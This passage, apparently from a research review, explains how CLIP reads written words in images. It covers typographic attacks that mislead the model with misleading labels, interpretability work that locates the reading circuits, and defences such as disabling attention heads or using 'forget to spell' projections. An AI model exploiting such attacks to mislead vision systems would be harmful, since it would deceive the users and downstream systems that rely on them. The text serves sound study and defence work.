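Finally, the researchers trained a larger model on about 107 million pairs from which they had removed images with detected text. It gave pictures of words an average score of 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's model. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% against 63.3%, but it had learned from about a quarter as many images. CLIP's design therefore does not make reading inevitable, and the strength of this ability depends heavily on the training pairs.

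### Do words and objects share a representation?

Lemesle and colleagues argue against the idea, suggested by CLIP's multimodal neurons, that the model represents a written word and the corresponding object in the same way. Psychologists have found that people name a pictured object more slowly if the wrong word is written on it, and that the delay is longer when the word and object are close in meaning. The usual explanation is that the word and the picture activate a shared set of concepts. Lemesle and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in CLIP, but the words that changed its answer were no closer in meaning to the original label than the words that did not.

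This test is not decisive because it compares two different measurements, a delay in people and a changed label in CLIP. In a second test, the researchers calculated how much CLIP's embeddings differed between each pair of 156 pictures from five categories, including animals, faces and scenes. Without added words, pictures from the same category formed clusters. Writing "animal" on every picture made all the embeddings more alike but left the clusters in place, and writing "person" had nearly the same effect. The word "animal" also did not bring pictures particularly close to those of real animals. Lemesle and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents written words separately from the things they name.

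Both a written word and a picture of the object can match the caption without resembling each other. Let v be the embedding of the caption "dog", scaled to length 1, and suppose that a photograph of a dog and a picture of the word "dog" each have a CLIP score of 0.3. Their embeddings, also scaled to length 1, then consist of 0.3 · v plus a remainder at right angles to v. The similarity between the two pictures is

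0.3² + (1 − 0.3²) · r = 0.09 + 0.91 · r

where r is the cosine similarity of the two remainders. If the remainders are unrelated, r is zero and the pictures have a similarity of only 0.09, although both match the caption well.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Goh and colleagues looked at individual neurons, and a layer can contain some that respond to both the word and the object and many that respond to only one. Lemesle and colleagues compared whole embeddings. Goh and colleagues also subtracted the average word, but Lemesle and colleagues describe no such step, so the general effect of adding red letters may have hidden smaller differences between words. Their results are stronger evidence against a largely shared representation than against a partly shared one.

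OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), provides further evidence that the encoder represents a written word separately from the object it appears on. DALL-E 2's decoder is a diffusion model trained to turn CLIP image embeddings back into pictures. The researchers gave it the embedding of a picture of a Granny Smith apple with a label reading "iPod". Given a choice of three captions for the picture, CLIP assigned "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. The decoder still usually drew apples and never drew an iPod.

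The embedding must therefore still contain information about the apple. CLIP's cosine similarities are usually multiplied by 100 before they are converted to probabilities, so a difference of only about 0.085 can produce such lopsided results. The test covered only a few pictures, but it shows that a written word can determine which caption scores highest without erasing the object from the embedding. In the same year, Materzyńska and colleagues trained projections that partly separate information about written words from information about objects.

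### Locating reading in attention heads

Goh and colleagues studied convolutional networks, but many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, which divides the picture into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. An additional class token gathers information from the patches over many layers, and the model computes the final embedding from it. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much information the class token takes from each patch.

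In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for reading in five models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They added a wrong category name to photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, then trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, some to identify the object and others the added word. Information about the object accumulated gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time.

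The researchers then gave each head a score. For a single picture, it is

share of attention on text = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

They calculated these shares for 10,000 photographs with text added along the bottom edge. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far higher than the rest. The highest-scoring head also attended more to the patches of some ordinary photographs, which turned out to contain incidental text such as watermarks.

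To test whether these heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues blocked them from passing information to the class token. They went through the heads in order of score and switched off those whose removal improved accuracy on the mislabelled photographs. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs would have fallen by 1 percentage point or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. For comparison, they used OCR software to find the text and then blurred it.

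| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy with misleading text | With heads switched off | With text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off at most a tenth of the heads gave about two thirds to nine tenths of the improvement that blurring did. It also raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0% on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes attached. In another experiment, the researchers left the heads on but changed how they divided their attention. The more attention went to the patches, the more often the added word determined the answer, which confirms that the heads carry information about the text.

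The modified models read much less well but did not lose the ability entirely. ViT-B's accuracy at identifying single words from a short list fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues also note that their method protects only the class token. Information about the text remains in the patch tokens, which some other systems use.

A high attention score shows where a head gets its information but not what that information represents. To study what it represents, researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry corresponds to something people can recognise. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) trained them on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32 version and included typographic attacks among its tests.

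Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a related kind of network with a separate set of dictionary entries for each attention head. They found two main kinds of entry. Some respond to pictures of similar things, such as Siamese cats. Others respond to pictures that have little in common except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". To distinguish them automatically, the researchers took the pictures that activated an entry and calculated the average similarity of their CLIP embeddings:

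clarity = average of cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) over all pairs of different pictures i and j

where uᵢ is the embedding of picture i. A low value suggests an entry for lettering. A second measure tests whether more attention to patches with text would strengthen the entry's response. Most heads contained predominantly one kind of entry, although the researchers left intermediate cases unclassified.

Liu and colleagues then redirected the attention of the lettering heads from the patches to the class token. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of misleading images, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, while lowering accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1%. A second version, which intervenes only when a head's output is unusually large compared with its output for pictures without text, kept the protection and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

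## When and why the optimizer wrote words

CLIPDraw also produced lettering for prompts other than "Yeti taking a selfie". Frans and colleagues found shapes resembling both words scattered across the drawing for "Third Eye". For "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?", the program drew a smiling face followed by letters resembling "CLIPDRAW". In a blog post about the program, Kevin Frans calls the written-out word the most prominent of its abstract symbols.

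A drawing could match its prompt in several ways at once, and writing was one of them. The drawing for "Fast Food" contains hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two joggers in a race. The one for "a painting of a starry night sky" looks like a painting and also shows a painter at a canvas, painting a second night sky. The Japanese word for "bicycle" produced something like a Google Maps screenshot with a Japanese-like character in the corner. This fits Goh and colleagues' finding that CLIP associates Japanese writing with Japan but captures little of its meaning.

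Frans and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples do not show how often it occurred. Most other accounts from 2021 have the same limitation, because people were describing a handful of their own pictures.

### Which generators could draw letters

A program can add the prompt's words to a picture only if it can draw letters. This is easy for CLIPDraw, which draws with curves, because a letter consists of a few strokes. Programs that adjust the image directly, without a trained generator, can also put letters anywhere. One such program, Vadim Epstein's CLIP+FFT, represents the image as a sum of wave patterns and adjusts the strength of each. In *Lucid deep dreaming* (AI Weirdness, around March 2021), Janelle Shane gave it the prompt "Tyrannosaurus Rex" and got an abstract, smeared picture with attempts at the word "tyrannosaurus" all over it.

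A prompt for a tyrannosaurus in a hoop skirt on a fashion runway produced a more realistic scene, and Shane mentioned no writing in it. Shane wondered whether "word graffiti" was less common when the prompt suggested a finely textured background, such as a library made of bones. She added that a newer version of the program might explain some of the improvement.

A programmer described similar results in the blog post *malazan clip features* (28 April 2021). The prompt was "Malazan", the name of a series of fantasy novels, and the program adjusted the pixels directly. The pictures resembled fantasy book covers, with attempts at the title, all misspelled.

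BigGAN could also produce letters, but only rough ones. Shane had used The Big Sleep to make sweets with messages on them by 8 February 2021, when FlowingData's *AI generated candy hearts* linked to the results. According to AI Weirdness' *Curse your valentine with these candy hearts*, the prompt "A candy heart that says HOLE" gave a legible word, "Stank Love" came out as "Stannk", and "Kiss Me" was unreadable. "A candy heart with a message" produced several lines of illegible text, and "a candy heart" produced no message.

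Most of these prompts asked for lettering, so they show what BigGAN could draw rather than what it added unasked. In an example from Colton and colleagues, it added the word "galaxy" to a funfair ride without being asked for lettering. Sometimes BigGAN drew neither the subject nor its name. When Shane tried "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" for an earlier post on AI Weirdness, the picture looked like a dog. This may be because BigGAN's code describes the whole image at once, as a member of some ImageNet category, which makes it hard to change a few strokes in one place.

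VQGAN's grid allows such local changes, and most reports of written prompt words concern VQGAN+CLIP. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) reports that the images often contain the prompt's text and shows examples for "peas", "corn" and "flower". Roboflow (2021), a computer vision software company, added "unreal engine" to a prompt about a raccoon driving a tractor. The pictures became more vibrant but also contained odd walls and text.

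Liu and Chilton (2022) examined the largest set of pictures in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*. It contained 5,493 VQGAN+CLIP images, mostly for prompts that combined a subject with an artistic style. They list text that emerges during the run as a recurring kind of failure, but do not say how many images contained it. Their main example is "happiness in the Dadaism style", for which the program wrote "DADA" across the picture. For "ASCII art", a style that builds images out of typed characters, the program produced rows of character-sized blurs but never legible text.

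*frank's image generation model, explained* describes an attempt to build a generator that would reproduce the text of invented tweets. It dismisses VQGAN+CLIP, DALL-E and GLIDE for this purpose because they wrote only occasionally and in a very limited way. This is compatible with the other reports, because a fragment such as half of the word "peas" is of little use to a project that needs whole sentences. In AI Weirdness' *AI-generated Valentine's Cards*, Shane similarly found that CLIP-based programs could make a somewhat legible sign only if the message was a word or two long and the prompt spelled it out.

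The evidence is weakest for diffusion models trained on ImageNet. They can change every pixel, and some of their training photographs contain signs or packaging, so they should be able to draw letters. But they also push the image towards a plausible photograph at each step, so words should appear mainly where a photograph might have them, such as on a shop front. This is inferred from how the method works, and no documented examples support it.

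Single pictures are weak evidence for differences between generators, because chance strongly affects each run. Liu and Chilton made nine images for each of 144 combinations of subject and style, changing only the random starting point, and found that this affected quality significantly. Roboflow observed that the composition was largely settled after about 100 rounds. Whether a picture contains a word may therefore depend on whether the initial noise happened to resemble letters. Only OCR counts over many runs, such as those by Materzyńska and colleagues, can distinguish chance from a real tendency.

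### A toy model of drawing and writing

The benefit of writing comes from the CLIP score itself and does not depend on VQGAN or gradient descent, since people discovered it without either. In Paint.wtf, an online game that Roboflow built with the company Booste, players drew absurd prompts such as "a shark in a barrel", and CLIP ranked the drawings. Roboflow's *How we built Paint.wtf, an AI that judges your art* (2021) reports that players soon found they could rank fairly high by writing the prompt on the canvas, so the company introduced a penalty for text.

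The highest CLIP score among more than 100,000 drawings in the game was 0.460, for a Utah hunting licence that used text. The best drawing without text, an elephant on top of a house, scored 0.441. This suggests that drawings with and without words could reach similar scores, but the gap does not measure the benefit of writing because the two drawings had different prompts.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a search might divide an image between the two. Suppose that letters fill a share f of the image and a depiction of the subject fills the rest. The image's score is then

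score = A · √(1 − f) + B · √f

where A is the gain from depicting the subject over the whole image and B is the gain from covering the whole image with writing. Both are gains over a blank picture. The square roots mean that the returns diminish, so a depiction that fills a quarter of the image already brings half of A. At the best share, moving a little more space from drawing to writing no longer changes the score:

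B / (2√f) = A / (2√(1 − f)), which gives f = B² / (A² + B²)

The table applies this to three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | A | B | Best share of letters | Score without letters | Score at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, such as "peas" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| Abstract, such as "focus" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| Nonsense string | 0 | 0.10 | 100% | 0 | 0.100 |

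Letters help even with the concrete prompt, for which drawing helps twice as much as writing. Letters covering 1% of the image add 0.010 and reduce the depiction's contribution by only 0.001. This might explain why VQGAN+CLIP wrote "peas" in a picture that already showed peas.

The model's predictions for the other two rows also have some support. Materzyńska and colleagues report that VQGAN+CLIP is more likely to produce text for nonsense strings, and suggest that this may be because such strings have no visual meaning. Liu and Chilton similarly think that the word "DADA" in generated images may have compensated for a style that was hard to depict. Dadaism is defined more by its attitude than by a look, and two annotators rated the program's Dadaist images an average of 1.42 out of 5.

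Across 51 subjects, Liu and Chilton also found that more concrete words tended to give better-rated pictures, with a correlation of 0.62. Abstract subjects worked only when the program found a symbol for them, such as an American flag for freedom. This supports giving abstract prompts a lower A, although people rated the pictures, whereas A stands for a gain in CLIP score.

The result depends on the square roots, which make the returns diminish. Without them, the score would be A · (1 − f) + B · f, and the best picture would contain only the subject or only writing, whichever brought the larger gain. Diminishing returns are plausible for lettering, because Lin and colleagues found that even small text could dominate the CLIP score. But the square root exaggerates the effect for very small shares. It implies that every picture should contain some lettering whenever B is above zero, whereas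 real letters have to reach a certain size before CLIP can read them.

The model also assumes that drawing and writing compete for space. In a real picture, the name on a funfair ride can be part of the depiction, and drawing and writing together may raise the score by more or less than the sum of their separate gains. One could investigate this by removing parts of a finished picture and measuring how far the score falls. Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021) did this in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, with a generated drawing of an apple tree for the prompt "apple". The main apple contributed most, followed by leaves and the trunk, but two purple marks with no obvious connection to apples were also among the ten most important strokes.

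Finally, the model identifies the best picture but doesn't cover how a search reaches it. Gradient descent can produce a word only if the steps towards it already raise the score. CLIP's tolerance of poor spelling probably helps. The "-ing" neuron that Goh and colleagues found also responds to similar spellings, so a few letter-like strokes may raise the score before they form a word. An almost correct word may also raise the score almost as much as a correct one, which would explain why results such as "Stannk" and the misspelled Malazan titles were so common.

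### Why cutouts and distortions leave letters in place

Small pixel changes can influence CLIP more than written words do. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, summarises Stanislav Fort's experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When Fort added a handwritten label with the correct category to every picture, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. But pixel changes too small for a person to notice could still make CLIP give a wrong answer with the correct label in view. Adding another copy of the label restored the right answer, and further pixel changes overturned it again.

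A search that could freely use such pixel patterns would have little need for letters. Fernando and colleagues at DeepMind evolved images by repeatedly comparing two candidates and replacing the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. They usually scored the images with a relative of CLIP that they had trained on a different dataset. When the candidates specified individual pixels, the search found images that scored highly but did not resemble the prompt. The researchers limited this problem by randomly changing each image's perspective before scoring it.

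Such distortions should weaken pixel patterns much more than letters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pixel pattern adds 0.15 to the score when intact but works in only one of ten distorted copies, while a written word adds 0.10 and remains legible in eight of ten. The pattern then adds 0.015 on average and the word adds 0.08, so the word contributes more under distortion even though it contributes less without it.

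CLIP can still recognise letters after augmentation because its training images included words in many sizes and typefaces, photographed from different angles. The augmentations were meant to favour features that people would recognise, which include letters.

This protection has limits. In the Malazan experiments, random changes of perspective led to fewer attempts at the title, and the remaining ones were even less successful. CLIPDraw also used perspective changes and still produced words, so the outcome may depend on how strong the distortion is. When the Malazan program rotated its crops a lot, the picture filled with mandala-like shapes. Circular ornaments look much the same from every angle, so one would expect them to survive strong rotation.

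More recent work suggests that letters also work on more than one model. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) optimizes an image against three CLIP models at once. A pattern that exploits the peculiarities of one model should do little to raise the scores from the other two, but all three may have learned to recognize written words. The method still includes a term to discourage text, which suggests that using three models was not enough to prevent it.

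Cutouts may also explain why the words often appear more than once. The program scores each crop separately, so a word in one corner helps only the crops that include it. If every crop showed exactly one quarter of the picture, a word in a single quarter would bring only a quarter of the benefit of repeating it in all four. The words scattered across "Third Eye" and the attempts at "tyrannosaurus" everywhere in Shane's picture fit this explanation, although neither case tests it.

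Horizontal flips should discourage writing more than other augmentations do. Crowson and colleagues and Schölzel both list them among the distortions in VQGAN+CLIP. A cat still looks normal when flipped, whereas a word becomes mirror writing, which is rare in captioned images. If the program flips half of the copies and CLIP cannot recognize mirror writing, the average gain from a word is halved. In the toy model, B falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The best share of letters drops from 20% to about 6% for the concrete prompt and from 80% to 50% for the abstract one. It stays at 100% for the nonsense string, because there is still nothing else to draw.

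Flips should therefore reduce writing without eliminating it. They should also produce mirrored words, because a word and its mirror image have the same average score when half of the copies are flipped. The starting noise would then determine which one appears. Counting mirrored words in runs with and without flips could test this.

### A flaw in the score or a correct match?

One can see the written words as the result of optimizing a flawed proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Users wanted a good picture of the subject, but the program optimized only the CLIP score, and adding letters was one way to raise it. Frans and colleagues describe this gap between a numerical objective and the desired result as a classic pitfall of making images by optimization.

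There is good evidence that when a search pushes the score far enough, a higher score no longer means a picture people prefer. Liu and Chilton saved pictures every 100 rounds up to 1,000 and asked annotators to choose the best from each run. The annotators most often chose the picture from round 200, followed by those from rounds 100 and 500, although the search kept optimizing the score through round 1,000. In one of Fernando and colleagues' runs, for the prompt "scream", the score kept rising while the picture began to look less like a scream.

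In Roboflow's comparison, the best of more than 3,000 human drawings for "raccoon driving a tractor" scored 0.425, while VQGAN+CLIP's image scored 0.564. That was also higher than any photograph scored with its own caption in a sample of a million from Unsplash. The image can hardly fit its description so much better than all of those photographs fit theirs, so here too, much of the extra score must come from something other than a better depiction.

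These findings show that the CLIP score is an imperfect proxy, but not that writing letters is a mistake. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions, and a third of the images in LAION-2B contain at least one visible word from their caption. The word "peas" in a picture is therefore evidence that its caption is "peas". A user who enters a one-word prompt also has not specified that they want a depiction, let alone one without lettering. Writing out a nonsense string may be the only sensible response to it.

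CLIP treats other ambiguous prompts the same way. In AI Weirdness' *Generating images from an internet grab bag* (July 2021), Shane asked VQGAN+CLIP for a toaster made of chrome and could not get one without some trace of the Google Chrome logo. On the web, "chrome" often refers to the browser, so the logo is a reasonable match for the prompt, even though it was unwanted.

A 2021 exchange in the Alignment Newsletter addressed the same question for image classification. Shah discussed the apple with the "iPod" label and objected to the term "attack" because it suggests that CLIP has made an elementary mistake. Shah argued that CLIP might well represent both the apple and the label, but had to complete a caption with a single category and gave the written one. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that CLIP could tell the two apart and deserved credit for being able to read. Single-word captions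 are often ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine), and Branwen pointed to tests in which more specific captions made such errors much rarer. Shah took up the results for the next issue.

The tests support Shah's view that the information about the apple is not lost, but not Branwen's claim that better wording solves the problem. In Lemesle and colleagues' experiment, captions that mentioned both the object and the written word reduced the errors, but many remained.

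The argument is also less reassuring for image synthesis than for classification. A classifier compares several captions for the same picture, so a more accurate caption can score higher. Suppose a picture of peas with lettering scores 0.30 for "peas" and 0.34 for "peas with the word 'peas' written on them". Given both captions, CLIP correctly chooses the second. A synthesis program with the prompt "peas" uses only the score for "peas". If that score would drop to 0.28 without the letters, the search favors keeping them, even if CLIP can easily tell the two kinds of picture apart. The more accurate caption affects the search only if the user adds it as a prompt with a negative weight.

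Users could still make the prompt more specific. In AI Weirdness' *The art of asking nicely*, also from July 2021, Shane added "dramatic atmospheric ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper" to a prompt about sheep on a hillside. The landscape became far more convincing, though the sheep did not. The same phrase greatly improved a picture of a desert road. Shane concluded that the program had scored the uglier version as a better match for the original prompt. That is possible, but the search may also have missed a better-looking picture with a higher score.

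These examples show that wording can change the kind of picture a user gets, but its effect on lettering is less clear. Shane's longer tyrannosaurus prompt seems to have produced less writing than the short one, but Roboflow got stray text after adding phrases to make a picture more impressive. A scene description gives the optimizer more to draw, whereas terms such as "unreal engine" may bring in the logos and captions that accompany such images on the web.

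Whether writing is a correct match therefore depends partly on the picture. A fantasy book cover with a title, or a funfair ride with a name on it, could easily appear on the web with the prompt as its caption. The smeared picture with "tyrannosaurus" all over it resembles no ordinary captioned image. The search seems to have accumulated features that each raise the score but do not form a picture anyone would have made. CLIP had little chance to learn that such a combination is a poor match, because OpenAI trained it on images people had put on the web, not on the output of programs that maximise its score.

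## Separating spelling from seeing in CLIP's embeddings

Since the lettering came from the CLIP score, changing the score might remove it. Materzyńska and colleagues looked for one set of directions in CLIP's embedding space that carries information about spelling and another that carries information about appearance. They then ran VQGAN+CLIP with each set alone and used OCR software to count the words in the pictures.

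### Matching photographs to written words

The researchers first checked whether CLIP's image encoder connects a written word with the thing it describes. Using only the image encoder, they embedded the photographs and an image of each category name written on a white background. They then assigned each photograph to the category whose word image had the most similar embedding. For example, a photograph of a playground was classified correctly if the closest word image read "playground".

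| Photographs | Matched to pictures of category names | Matched to text captions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 15.58% | 37.25% | 0.27% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 10.58% | 56.72% | 0.10% |

Matches to word pictures are far less accurate than matches to captions, but they are about 57 and 106 times better than chance. (The paper prints the two guessing rates in the wrong order.) The image encoder therefore relates written words to what they describe. Some matches may have a simpler cause, since a photograph of a shop can contain a sign with the word "shop".

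The researchers next tested whether CLIP can read strings that aren't real words. They made pictures of 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. When matching a picture to one of 20,000 strings, CLIP chose correctly for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the nonsense strings. When matching a string to a picture, it chose correctly for 91.46% and 79.19%, respectively. A random guess would be right 0.005% of the time.

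CLIP had probably never encountered most of the nonsense strings, so it must capture something about individual letters rather than only recognising familiar words as whole shapes. The advantage of 12 to 15 percentage points for real words suggests that familiarity still helps.

These results did not show whether spelling and meaning are so mixed in the embedding that removing spelling would damage meaning. To find out, the researchers trained two projections.

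### Training the projections

A projection is a matrix W that turns an embedding of 512 numbers into a shorter list. Each new number is a weighted sum of the original 512, so the projection can keep some directions of the embedding space and discard others. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained one projection, "learn to spell", to keep information about written words and another, "forget to spell", to discard it.

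Each training example had five parts:

- x_i, a photograph from ImageNet
- y_i, the name of its category as text, in the form "an image of ..."
- x_t, a picture of a word on a white background
- y_t, the same word as text
- x_it, the photograph with the word written on it

The researchers chose the words at random, so they had no connection with the photographs. Half were nonsense strings, and the rest came from a list of 182,329 English words. The labelled photograph x_it therefore shares its scene with x_i and its lettering with x_t, which makes it possible to reward one kind of match and penalise the other:

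| Kind of match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Seeing | x_i with y_i, x_it with y_i, x_it with x_i |
| Spelling | x_t with y_t, x_it with x_t, x_it with y_t |

Each pair has its own loss, which works like the one in CLIP's training. If L_see is the sum of the three seeing losses and L_spell the sum of the three spelling losses, the full objectives are

learn to spell: L_spell − L_see + γ · R(W)

forget to spell: L_see − L_spell + γ · R(W)

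Because of the minus sign, a projection lowers its total loss by getting the unwanted matches wrong. The researchers tried various subsets of the six losses. Their final "learn to spell" model uses all three spelling losses and one seeing loss, and their final "forget to spell" model uses all three seeing losses and one spelling loss.

The last term, with γ set to 0.5, keeps the projection orthogonal:

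R(W) = ‖I − W Wᵀ‖

Here I is the identity matrix, and R(W) is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Such a matrix keeps part of the embedding space and scales all the directions it keeps equally. The constraint applies within each projection. The researchers trained the two projections separately, and the directions one keeps need not be at right angles to those the other keeps.

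To choose the size of the "learn to spell" projection, Materzyńska and colleagues tried every multiple of 32 from 32 to 512 dimensions, training only to match pictures of words with their text strings. Accuracy was highest at 64 dimensions and fell steadily at larger and smaller sizes. At 512, it was nearly the same as without a projection, as expected, because a square matrix with zero orthogonality penalty only rotates or mirrors the space and leaves all angles unchanged. They conclude that 64 dimensions are enough to encode the ability to recognise written text.

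The number of dimensions needed depends on the task, however. The researchers also tested the projections on IIIT5K, a collection of words cropped from photographs, where CLIP had to choose from 1,000 words. Unmodified CLIP was right 69.43% of the time, compared with 67.67% with a 128-dimensional projection and 64.56% with a 64-dimensional one. Photographed words seem to need somewhat more than 64 dimensions, though 128, a quarter of the embedding, is almost enough. For the "forget to spell" projection, the best size was 256 dimensions.

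The final models performed as follows on images and words that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Task | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a photograph | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Classify a photograph with a word written on it | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
| Match a picture of a real word to its string | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
| Match a picture of a nonsense word to its string | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |
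| Match a photograph with a real word on it to that word's string | 62.57% | 90.30% | 0.18% |

"Learn to spell" classifies photographs at close to chance accuracy (0.1%) but reads much better than CLIP. The discarded directions had evidently interfered with comparisons between spellings, especially for nonsense words.

"Forget to spell" barely recognizes written words, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs is 6.35 points lower than CLIP's. A version trained with only the three seeing losses reached 51.52%, so the penalty for spelling accounts for only about one point of the drop. Halving the size of the embedding may account for much of the rest.

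### How a projection changes the search

To use a projection in VQGAN+CLIP, the program multiplies both the image embedding u and the prompt embedding v by W before it compares them:

projected score = (Wu · Wv) / (|Wu| |Wv|)

The rest of the search stays the same. As an invented example, suppose an embedding had only three entries, one for looking like peas, one for containing the letters of "peas", and one for everything else. The caption "peas" has the embedding (2, 2, 1), a picture of peas has (1, 0, 3), and the same picture with the word added has (1, 1, 3). The ordinary CLIP score is 0.53 without the word and 0.70 with it, so the search favours the picture with the word.

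A projection that removes the middle entry turns the caption into (2, 1) and both pictures into (1, 3). Both pictures now score 0.71, so adding the word no longer raises the score.

The gradient changes in the same way. With p = Wu and q = Wv, the gradient of the projected score with respect to the image embedding is

Wᵀ · ( q / (|p| |q|) − projected score · p / |p|² )

Multiplying by Wᵀ gives a combination of the rows of W, which are the directions that the projection keeps, so the gradient never points in a discarded direction. If a few letter-like strokes change the embedding only in discarded directions, the gradient does not steer the search toward developing them into a word. In practice, letters probably also affect some of the directions that "forget to spell" keeps, so the projection should reduce how much writing improves the score, but words could still appear.

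In the toy model of drawing and writing, "forget to spell" reduces B, the gain from writing, to nearly zero. The best picture for "peas" or "focus" then contains almost no letters. For a nonsense string, the gain from drawing is also zero, so the score barely guides the search. "Learn to spell" removes most of the gain from drawing, so the best picture is almost all letters.

### Counting the written words

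For the generation experiment, the researchers used 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings as prompts, none of which had been used to train the projections. They generated pictures with ordinary VQGAN+CLIP and with each of the two projections, then searched the results for text with EasyOCR, an open-source OCR program. They counted a picture as containing text if a detected word covered more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

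Across all prompts, the detection rate for "learn to spell" was 25.43% higher than for ordinary VQGAN+CLIP and 54.92% higher than for "forget to spell". If these figures are percentage points, the rate for ordinary VQGAN+CLIP was 29.49 points above that for "forget to spell". The researchers put the "forget to spell" rate close to zero, so ordinary VQGAN+CLIP would have produced a detectable word in very roughly 30% of pictures and "learn to spell" in about 55%. Nearly half the pictures therefore had no detectable word even when the score was based almost entirely on spelling, which suggests that the generator and the search also limit the amount of writing.

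The differences were larger for real words than for nonsense strings. Materzyńska and colleagues found that ordinary VQGAN+CLIP already tended to write out nonsense strings, so a score that rewards only spelling made less difference for them.

The example pictures are consistent with the counts. With "forget to spell", the program depicted "peas", "police", "time" and "focus" without the letters seen in the ordinary versions. With "learn to spell", it produced imperfect but legible letters. For nonsense prompts, the "forget to spell" pictures still contained writing-like textures, though the researchers found them closer to Asian scripts than to the Latin alphabet, possibly because all the training words used Latin letters. The projection may have learned to discard the differences between such words while keeping a more general association between meaningless strings and the look of writing.

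The detection rule behind the counts is very lenient about spelling. If the two shared letters can be anywhere in the word, "table" counts as a match for "peas", because both contain an "e" and an "a". A string of five random letters has about a 21% chance of sharing at least two letters with a prompt of five different letters. If both have eight letters, the chance is about 72%. The rule therefore mainly detects large lettering, and a match is weak evidence that the program wrote the right word.

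The size requirement, on the other hand, is strict. In a 400 by 400 pixel picture, a word 200 pixels wide would have to be more than 80 pixels tall. Many small copies of the prompt would not count, however legible. The rough estimate of 30% could therefore be too high or too low for how often VQGAN+CLIP wrote its prompt.

The three scores can be compared with more confidence because the same rule applies to all of them. The researchers also inspected the OCR results by eye and judged them accurate, but they did not check how often a detected word would match the prompt of an unrelated picture, which would have shown how many matches were coincidences.

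"Learn to spell" produced 17.5% more text detections with the orthogonality term than without it. Without the term, the "forget to spell" pictures all showed the same pattern on a red background, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 12.89%. A likely explanation is that an unconstrained matrix can stretch a few directions so much that they dominate every comparison. An image that is extreme in those directions could then score well for many different prompts.

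The "forget to spell" projection is a compact way to reduce unwanted lettering. It consists of 131,072 numbers, and applying it takes one matrix multiplication per embedding. Materzyńska and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts remain visible in the pictures even with the projection. They also note that "learn to spell" cannot guarantee correctly written words. They used image generation to study the projections rather than to improve the pictures, and did not measure whether "forget to spell" made the images better or worse in other ways.

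### Effects on classification

A projection that ignores writing should also protect CLIP against typographic attacks. To test this, the researchers photographed 20 objects with eight misleading labels. CLIP identified the object in 49.4% of the photographs without the "forget to spell" projection and in 77.2% with it. The projection was trained only on computer-rendered text, but the improvement carried over to real labels.

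The paper's main text lists 180 photographs, but a figure caption and the project page by Materzyńska and colleagues list 200. The percentages fit 180, since 89 and 139 correct answers would give 49.4% and 77.2%. They don't fit 200, which would give only multiples of 0.5%.

Writing a word on ImageNet images lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 24 points, from 56.72% to 33.04%. With the "forget to spell" projection, accuracy dropped by about 10 points, from 50.37% to 40.62%.

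In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui later compared the published projection with two other defences. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) trains the image encoder further on mislabelled pictures, then mixes its new weights with the old. Azuma and Matsui's own method leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a learned artificial word before the category name in each caption.

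| Test images | CLIP | Projection | Mixed weights | Added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled objects from Materzyńska and colleagues | 43.27% | 77.78% | 53.22% | 71.93% |
| Mislabelled objects from the weight-mixing study | 50.00% | 55.45% | 58.18% | 63.64% |
| Mislabelled objects photographed by Azuma and Matsui | 47.20% | 57.60% | 53.60% | 58.00% |
| Ten ordinary datasets, average | 61.55% | 49.50% | 59.63% | 60.91% |
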